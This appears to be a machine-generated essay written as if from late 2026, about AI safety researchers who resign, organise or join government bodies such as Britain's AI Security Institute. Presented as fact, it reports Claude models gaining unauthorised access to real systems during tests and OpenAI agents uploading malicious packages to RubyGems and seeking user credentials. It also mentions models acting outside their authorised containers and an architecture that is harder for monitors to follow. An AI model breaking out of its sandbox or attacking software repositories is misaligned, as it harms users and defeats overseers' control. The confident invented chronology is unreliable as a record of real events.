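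Staff had a much clearer success in the same month. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

The journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox in May 2024. Within about a week, Sam Altman apologised and OpenAI told former employees it wouldn't enforce the agreements or take back their shares.

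Kokotajlo and the others who objected had little formal power, but their story embarrassed OpenAI in front of the researchers it wanted to hire. OpenAI kept the terms while only insiders knew about them and dropped them within days of publication, so they would probably have lasted much longer if everyone had signed and kept quiet. OpenAI also gave up very little, because dropping the agreements didn't delay a model or use any computing power, whereas keeping its promise to the Superalignment team would have taken computing power away from products.

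The change made later departures more informative, because people could explain why they had left. Their motives still weren't always clear. In early 2025, people who follow the field disagreed about how many safety researchers had left a leading company in protest. Some said one or two, and others said about six. One former OpenAI employee said he had left because he distrusted its leaders, not because he thought its safety policies were bad. He found it hard to know which policies a company should adopt.

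### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He worked on pretraining, so his job was to make models more capable. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake.

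Coxon told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also thought employees' fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped them justify pushing ahead. His resignation is therefore much stronger evidence of what an insider expected than of misconduct.

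He had been at Anthropic for only four months and had no authority there, but he did have credibility. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he couldn't profit from making its technology sound powerful. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he was attacking OpenAI too.

His post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and Olson's *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us* later put the figure at nearly 150 million. Much of the attention came from colleagues who agreed with him. Three Anthropic researchers went public that night, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). One was Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science work at the company. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

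Their support made Coxon harder to dismiss than Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic and left in February, warning in a letter that "the world is in peril". Sharma said he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but gave few details about Anthropic. In a reply quoted by CNN (2026), the company thanked him and pointed out that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. Anthropic would have struggled to discount Hubinger's view in a similar way, because he knew its alignment work.

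Coxon's effect is less clear. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that the warning might complicate Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead in November. Four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace and committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators. But he gave other reasons, including the attack on Hugging Face, and four days is a short time to write such an essay and settle a company's policy. Amodei would probably have published it anyway, though Coxon may have affected the timing.

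### Two researchers leave for METR

Joe Benton, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic, left in late August. He had planned to explain his decision later, but after Coxon's resignation he wanted to do so sooner. Josh Engels left a safety job at Google DeepMind at about the same time. Both told NBC News that the public needed to know more about incidents involving advanced AI. They were joining METR to investigate cases in which AI systems depart from people's instructions or intentions, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

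Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that many safety staff at AI companies feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He thinks competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an accident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck.

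He thinks even holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win. He believes people can build the technical tools for this, but that companies lack the political will, and also the legal cover, because an agreement to restrain themselves could violate competition law. He doesn't expect the political will to appear while outsiders can't see the most advanced systems. He says a company could lose control of its models and the public might never know. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving and how close they are to building AI that improves itself. He also wants them to report near-misses as well as accidents, and to let outsiders check their safety plans against minimum standards.

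Two disclosures that week supported him. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, reports that Anthropic had just identified a fourth case of a Claude model gaining unauthorised access to a real system during a test. The case dated from January, eight months earlier. The company expanded its review to about 481 million transcripts. Other researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a repository of software packages, in May. The agents had uploaded hundreds of malicious packages and tried to obtain users' credentials. The attack on Hugging Face came two months later, so an earlier report of the RubyGems attack might have helped to prevent it.

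METR gained two people who know how frontier companies work, and by October it had staff inside Anthropic. It would probably have sent evaluators there even without Benton and Engels, because the companies' commitments didn't depend on whom METR hired. Anthropic lost a team leader from a safety staff of more than a hundred. The exchange reduced risk only if Benton's findings at METR prevent more harm than he could have prevented with his old team.

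### Petitions and influence inside OpenAI

In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI also acted together, signing an open letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. They argued that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The letter was an attempt to build enough trust between the rival companies for each to hold firm, but the administration still banned Anthropic from the Pentagon.

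More than 1,000 employees at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and elsewhere in the industry signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", which supported the possibility of a slowdown. Amodei's essay and the summer's attacks also added to the pressure to slow down, so nobody can say which of the companies' September promises resulted from the petition. The petition did make it harder for executives to claim that only outsiders wanted a slower pace.

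*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who have extraordinary influence at OpenAI and other companies because they are scarce and a company can't build better models without them. They also post freely on social media, and some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people.

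OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised openly. Employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with legislators. OpenAI backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

The employees may be taking too much credit. OpenAI says it values internal debate, but that its policies follow from what it sees in its own technology. Curi's sources say executives were also reacting to a political backlash, and that companies had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. OpenAI would probably have moved towards accepting regulation anyway, though more slowly. The abandoned donation is easier to connect to the researchers, because they had objected to that particular group.

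Their influence also causes problems in Washington, where officials complain that companies support a proposal one month and oppose it the next. One person close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

On 1 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the "deep level of trust" that safe systems require. Wiblin reports that managers gave each a different and weak reason in simultaneous meetings, and that the dismissals reportedly grew out of a leak investigation. The blogger Scott Alexander believes the accusation of leaking is false and that OpenAI punished people who happened to be near the leak. Outsiders can't check either version. Whatever happened, OpenAI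 evidently thought it could do without all three at once. The leverage Curi describes belongs mainly to people a company needs to build its next model, and safety researchers are often not among them.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, trained models to use computers, and later led the team responsible for its internal research infrastructure. He left about three months before publishing a letter to his former colleagues on 1 December 2026. In it, he mainly argues that Anthropic's belief that it must stay ahead has sped up the race.

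杨 (2026), in *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火*, an article on the Chinese site DoNews, summarises a former Anthropic researcher's account of how the company's strategy changed. Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should do capabilities research at all. Later it wanted to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Finally, it went from finding self-improving AI acceptable to finding it worth pursuing. At each stage, the company reasoned that a careful company should lead because otherwise a less careful one would.

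Zarkesh argues that the more certain people are that their company is good for the world, the more they feel obliged to win, and the harder they find it to accept a precaution that might lose them the lead. He calls this the paradox of competitive altruism and gives the weakening of Anthropic's promise to pause as an example. He also thinks that Anthropic's progress drives OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and that Chinese developers speed up by training on the outputs of Anthropic's models.

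He says another effect is distrust. When OpenAI published its pretraining scores, he says, people at Anthropic found it easier to see a competitive move than a sincere offer to cooperate. This distrust could matter a great deal. Suppose each company will be careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will be too. Suppose also that Anthropic thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI will be careful, and that a careful company is three times as likely as a reckless one to publish such scores. Publication should then raise Anthropic's estimate to 75%, which is enough for it to be careful. If its staff assume that a reckless company would be just as likely to publish, the estimate stays at 50% and both companies race.

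Zarkesh saw the distrust himself, and he admits that he shared it and didn't notice how much it shaped his judgement until he left. His evidence for the rest of his account is weaker. He joined Anthropic more than three years after it began, so he must have learned about its early strategy from others, and OpenAI and Google have commercial reasons to race regardless of what Anthropic does. He also credits the company for its alignment research, for giving evaluators access and for delaying its next model.

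Anthropic had already answered this kind of criticism in June, when it wrote that slowing self-improvement would be good, but that if this "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically, it could leave everyone less safe". Amodei also defends what he calls a race to the top, in which a leading developer's safety methods spread to other companies. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* reports Zarkesh's reply that a company can hardly lead by example once it has alienated the people it wants to influence. He complains that Amodei devoted only one sentence to an important safety disclosure by OpenAI.

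He asks Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking, and his former colleagues to meet more people from other companies. Both requests would take little effort. The letter can't have caused Anthropic to delay its next model, since in it he already praises the company for the delay, and it is too recent to have had much other effect.

### Staying, leaving or organising

An employee who disagrees with her company can argue inside it, leave and speak out, or organise with her colleagues. How well each works depends on how much the company would lose by giving in.

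Suppose losing a good researcher costs a company $30 million and delaying a model by a month costs it $1 billion (both figures are invented). One researcher who credibly threatens to leave could stop a $25 million donation, but it would take 34 researchers making the same threat together to get a month's delay. This fits the record up to 2026. Individuals and small groups got companies to drop a contract term and a political donation, but OpenAI didn't give the Superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

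When an employee quits, the company loses one person and that person can say publicly whatever they are free to disclose, but quitting usually works only once. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, suggests that people who want to quit first consider threatening to do so unless they get what they want. When a document leaks, companies check how often each employee opened it, and they tend to suspect whoever complained about the same issue beforehand. Someone who argues openly inside the company may therefore lose the option of an anonymous warning later. Alexander's contacts recommend that people who decide to disclose something secretly talk to Psst, a non-profit that gives technology workers legal advice.

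He is most interested in organising. A group called the Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff already supports employees who want to stay and push for change. American labour law protects what it calls concerted activity, which takes only two workers and doesn't require an official union. His account of the law comes to roughly this:

| What employees do | What the law gives them |
|---|---|
| Discuss or plan demands together | The company may not fire them for it |
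| Strike over working conditions | The company may not fire them for striking, but may replace them and keep the replacements |
| Strike over a safety issue unrelated to their own jobs | No protection from being fired |
| Form a union with majority support | The company has to bargain in good faith, but the union has less freedom to campaign on other issues |

Many safety demands count as working conditions, including audits, whistleblower protection and the size of the safety team. A demand to limit self-improving AI might also count, because such AI would automate the researchers' jobs. Alexander doesn't expect courts to treat the end of the world as a matter of working conditions, because it would affect everything else too. He thinks the gaps in the law matter little, because a company wouldn't dare to fire dozens of nearly irreplaceable people.

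A more important gap for safety staff is that the law generally doesn't protect supervisors, which may leave out team leaders such as Hubinger. The law also doesn't cover staff in other countries, including those at Google DeepMind's London headquarters.

Alexander's most ambitious idea is for employees at rival AI companies to agree to refuse the same work. He imagines that OpenAI's managers want to build a looped transformer, a design whose reasoning is harder for monitors to follow, and say that Anthropic will do it first if they don't. OpenAI's employees ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if their company built one. If the answer is yes, employees at both companies can refuse, and neither company has to fear that the other will build it first. Competition law stops the companies from making this deal themselves, but their workers might be able to, because courts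 examine agreements between unions less strictly than agreements between companies.

He admits that this example may be borderline legal, especially if it looks like a disguised agreement between the two chief executives. He would still welcome such attempts, because he thinks AGI might arrive before a lawsuit ends and he expects weak penalties. A cautious employee might not want to rely on the courts being that slow. Meta or a Chinese developer could also build the design anyway. But a company's promise is more credible when its staff will strike if managers break it, and organised staff could also demand the evaluators that companies promised in September.

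The largest collective action by AI staff so far didn't serve safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. Many of them had shares to sell in a deal that his dismissal put at risk. Whether a union slowed a company down would depend on what most of its members wanted. Alexander also warns that the opportunity for collective action may be brief, because AI could start to make researchers replaceable as soon as 2027.

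### Pressure from outside

Wiblin argues that the field needs more people who hold AI companies to account in public, including investigative journalists, experts and employees willing to object loudly. He thinks such work has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort put into it, and expects it to matter more as events move too fast for legislation. He says it works because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and the companies fear their staff will conclude they are working for the bad guys. Outside pressure therefore depends partly on having employees who care. In the case of OpenAI's agreements, a journalist embarrassed the company with evidence from insiders.

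When the text of Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked, critics attacked it, and Wiblin urged Anthropic's own staff to object. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and described it as a communication problem. Anthropic's proposed rewrite would let states set standards for evaluators and rules for kill switches. According to Wiblin, it wouldn't let states halt a model, which was the critics' main concern.

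Amodei also wrote a long public reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode, as Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin had listed decisions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's stated values. One was a letter to Congress that blamed break-ins by Anthropic's models on a configuration mistake "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked the letter back. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, such as holding back Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. He had made most of those decisions before the argument began, so they are little evidence of what criticism can achieve.

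A company can also decline to answer. On 10 August 2026 the congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic about the same break-ins. It replied two weeks later, but Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because it left most of his questions without full answers and omitted the logs he had requested. He also wanted to know how often a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised container in the past year, and Anthropic hadn't told him.

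## What do safety-minded people in government achieve?

When Greg Casar asked Anthropic about break-ins by its models, he had to know which logs to request. Few legislators or ministers could work this out alone, so they rely on staff who understand the technology. Some of those staff went into government because they worry about AI risk.

### Work that doesn't have to wait

Most of what safety-minded people in government do doesn't require a method for aligning an AGI. They test models for dangerous abilities, help write disclosure and audit rules, brief ministers, award research grants and plan for emergencies. Britain's October 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Such a unit has to find an agent, cut off its access and work out what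 it has done.

Tests are most useful when they find a flaw. If officials get a chatbot to give them a recipe for anthrax, its safeguards are too weak, but if they fail, the safeguards may be strong or the officials may have stopped too soon.

Judging a safety case is harder. In a hypothetical set of 100 safety cases for very capable models, only 20 are sound. An official who approves 90% of the sound cases and 30% of the unsound ones would approve 18 sound cases and 24 unsound ones, so more than half of her approvals would be mistakes. If she approved only 5% of the unsound cases, 4 of her 22 approvals would be mistakes. But she can't become that accurate until researchers know how to tell an aligned model from one that pretends to be aligned.

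In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. An official who agrees can reject a safety case for such a system if it depends on those techniques, but she has no good grounds for approving it.

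### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. Earlier that year, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told him that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. The institute puts its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, and it has priority access to public supercomputers. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would pay for almost two years of the institute's work at £66 million a year.

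Several of its leaders come from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI and has advised the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that the government had made Leung the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

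These jobs can cost people a lot of money. Staff below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down company packages worth millions of dollars, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026. A $100,000 stake could have grown to about $22.5 million over that time, or less if the company issued new shares.

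The institute tests leading models before companies release them. In April, it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos. The institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, while The New York Times reports that companies don't tell its researchers how they train their top models. It has no regulatory power, so it can't make a company hand over a model or hold one back.

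### Which decisions its findings changed

The clearest changes that safety-minded people in government have brought about are repairs to AI models. In the spring, the institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips. The team passes such results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. It has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. The companies might have found some of these gaps themselves, but probably not all, since they had already released the models or were about to. Outsiders can't easily check how well the repairs work, because the institute keeps much of its research private.

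Its tests of hacking ability had a less certain effect. The institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had become much faster at a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a skilled person 20 hours. It published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. But Anthropic had already decided not to release Mythos to the public. The findings gave other people an independent reason to believe the company's warning, which is valuable when a company might be exaggerating the power of its product.

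The institute's advice got furthest in late November, when its directors wrote to the prime minister. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they stressed how uncertain they were. They also thought that AI that improves itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

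Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, a plan for the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027, and work by the institute on international standards.

The prime minister seems to have acted on his advisers' warning, but he had other reasons too. He had just spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, and the week before, a cyberattack, which he said had used AI tools, had forced the welfare ministry to take services offline. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help, but he announced no binding requirements for them. The compact would come in November 2027 at the earliest, and Burnham admitted that the world couldn't wait that long.

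### Civil servants who fund alignment research

The AI Security Institute also pays for alignment research, which complicates any choice between alignment and government jobs. Its Alignment Project, launched in 2025, brings together governments, companies and charities. According to the institute, the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million, and researchers can also get computing power, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*.

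OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. Other backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. A civil servant who persuades such organisations to pay into one fund may bring about more alignment research than she could do herself. If an expert on the highest ordinary salary makes the £27 million 5% more useful by choosing better projects, she adds £1.35 million of value, more than nine times her annual salary.

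The 5% figure is invented. Nobody can yet know how good the choices were, because the first researchers received their grants in February 2026, so most have had their grants for less than a year.

The AI Security Institute has also funded work that has little to do with alignment. According to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*, it awarded 20 projects up to £200,000 each to protect systems such as financial markets, healthcare and transport from AI-related disruption. That work would keep some value even if every model were aligned, because people could still use an aligned model to attack a hospital.

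### What happened to the American institute

The United States set up a similar body, the AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department. Christiano led its safety work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its emphasis away from safety. An executive order asks developers to submit new models for review, but submission is voluntary. By the autumn the body had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

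CAISI has struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns lasted less than a week in April 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns when it realised he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Since then, the head of the government's standards agency has also been running the centre.

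NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the White House also left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of security flaws across federal agencies. By then the centre had published assessments of several Chinese models. But it later stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

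In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could soften or suppress the staff's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence, but outsiders would still learn little from any tests it didn't publish.

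So safety-minded staff could still have some influence in Washington, but in 2026 they had little protection. Burns's removal also suggests that experience at an AI company, which the British institute looks for, can count against an American official when that company has fallen out with the president.

### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

Few congressional offices can afford an AI specialist, and Congress closed its own technical advisory office in 1995. Non-profits partly fill the gap by paying for fellows. TechCongress has placed more than a hundred technologists in congressional offices since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022, has placed dozens of people in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

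Counting placements doesn't measure what the fellows changed. An evaluator could compare offices that got a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one, but neither programme seems to have published such a comparison. The study would be hard to do because most bills fail regardless of who works on them, and a fellow's best contribution may be persuading her office to drop a clause that wouldn't work.

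Several years ago, someone who worked in AI policy guessed that only about 25 people were doing good, relevant work in the field, and doubted that someone who could do either policy or technical work should become the 200th technical safety researcher. If each field's output grows with the square root of its headcount, and the output of both is equally valuable, the next person adds 2.8 times as much in a field of 25 as in one of 200. A September 2025 count found about 600 technical and 500 non-technical people, which reduces that advantage to roughly 10%. But the 500 include campaigners and researchers who rarely deal with officials, so people who can advise a government directly may still be much scarcer than technical researchers.

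The same person thought that most policy staff needn't spend months studying alignment, because they can call three to five experts they trust. The reply was that staff must first be able to tell whose judgement to trust. Calling experts works well for questions with an accepted answer, such as how a model's safeguards work, but less well for a safety case, because the experts disagree.

### Who pays the advisers

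In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first Horizon fellows. By then, fellows were working in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees that deal with AI. Critics feared that a billionaire's foundation was steering Washington's attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. They also feared this might benefit the leading AI companies, with which the foundation had ties.

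Supporters can answer that a fellow takes instructions from her office, not from the foundation. They can add that industry funds fellows too. That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific association. If safety foundations stopped funding fellows, the ones funded by companies would still be there.

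A funder can have influence without instructing anyone, by choosing programmes that attract people who already share its worries. Congress could avoid this problem by paying for its own experts, as the British government does. The British arrangement still includes company money, since OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. OpenAI says its contribution doesn't influence which projects get grants, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*.

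### Advice that could start a race

Advisers who insist that AI will be enormously powerful may persuade a government to build it before others do. One outside critic of the AI safety movement thinks such warnings have already backfired once, by inspiring software entrepreneurs to found OpenAI. The critic expects that once the US government is convinced of AI's power, it will develop AI for the military, as it has done with other powerful technologies.

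The earlier table of two developers shows how this could happen. In its worse case, a developer whose rival is careful gets 54 from being careful too and 50 from racing. If an adviser convinces a government that winning is worth 200 instead of 100, and that a tie is therefore worth 110, the government gets 99 from being careful and 100 from racing. It then races, although its view of the danger hasn't changed. If the adviser also convinces the government that racing brings a 70% chance of catastrophe instead of 50%, it gets 60 from racing and stays careful. An adviser who convinces a government only of AI's power can therefore do harm, even if everything she says is true.

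Events in Washington look partly like what the critic predicted. In October, after a series of warnings from AI companies and their staff, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America in the lead. Its members include a senior Pentagon official. Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief who heads it, had rejected a pause because other countries were continuing to develop AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

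Safety advisers probably did not cause this. Trump had largely dismissed their warnings, and he already wanted to beat China. The companies also have a strong incentive to tell him how powerful their products are. At the time, the government's safety centre had no permanent head.

British ministers heard about the power and the danger of AI, and responded differently. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasts Burnham's call for international guardrails with Trump's view that AI needs only a strong and smart president. But a government can take the warnings seriously and still want its own AI industry. The Budget that gave the institute £120 million also gave £140 million to a unit that backs British AI companies.

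### Elections and resignations

A new government can undo much of this work. The Trump administration changed the American centre's name, priorities and leadership. Representative Jay Obernolte wants Congress to make the centre permanent by law. That would make it harder to close but wouldn't guarantee a good director or an adequate budget.

The British institute has fared better, surviving a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister. In 2025 it had to replace "Safety" in its name with "Security". GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes how it also gained a team on criminal misuse and new partners in the interior and defence ministries. Its work on alignment continued, and its budget is now growing. Anyone can use many of its testing tools, so some of its work would survive even if it closed.

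Staff can also leave for companies that pay far more. Suppose newcomers at a government institute need six months to become useful. If they stay for two years on average, the institute loses a quarter of their time to training, but only an eighth if they stay for four. An official who hopes for a company job might also go easy on a possible employer. But some people move from companies to government, as Leung did, and experts may be more willing to join if they know they can leave again. Longer contracts or a ban on moving straight to a tested company would reduce the conflict of interest, but would also put off some applicants.

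### One person in government or in a company

Someone who could work in either place has to weigh several differences.

| | UK institute | US centre | Safety job at a frontier company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Leading models before release, but little about their training | Models that companies choose to submit | Unreleased models and the people who train them |
| Authority | Advises ministers but can't give companies orders | Advises the administration | Can change a model or its safeguards if managers agree |
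| Speed | Days for a test, a year or more for an international agreement | Depends on the White House | As fast as managers allow |
| Reversibility | A new government can change its remit | Has had three names and two short-lived directors | Managers can dissolve a team or drop a promise |

The company job is better for access and usually for speed. Government's main advantage is that a rule can bind every company at once. In an invented case with five frontier companies, an employee has a 10% chance of getting her company to adopt a precaution, while an official has a 1% chance of bringing about a law that makes all five adopt it. The employee can expect 0.1 adoptions and the official 0.05. But if managers drop the precaution after two years on average and the law lasts eight, the employee can expect 0.2 company-years of precaution and the official 0.4. If the precaution works only when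 every company takes it, the employee achieves nothing unless the other four companies adopt it too.

No official at the British institute or the American centre can pass such a law, so the 1% depends on ministers and legislators. A fellow in Congress works closest to them, though she never sees an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft are both unfinished as of December 2026, so she could help most by spotting a clause that lets companies choose a lenient evaluator.
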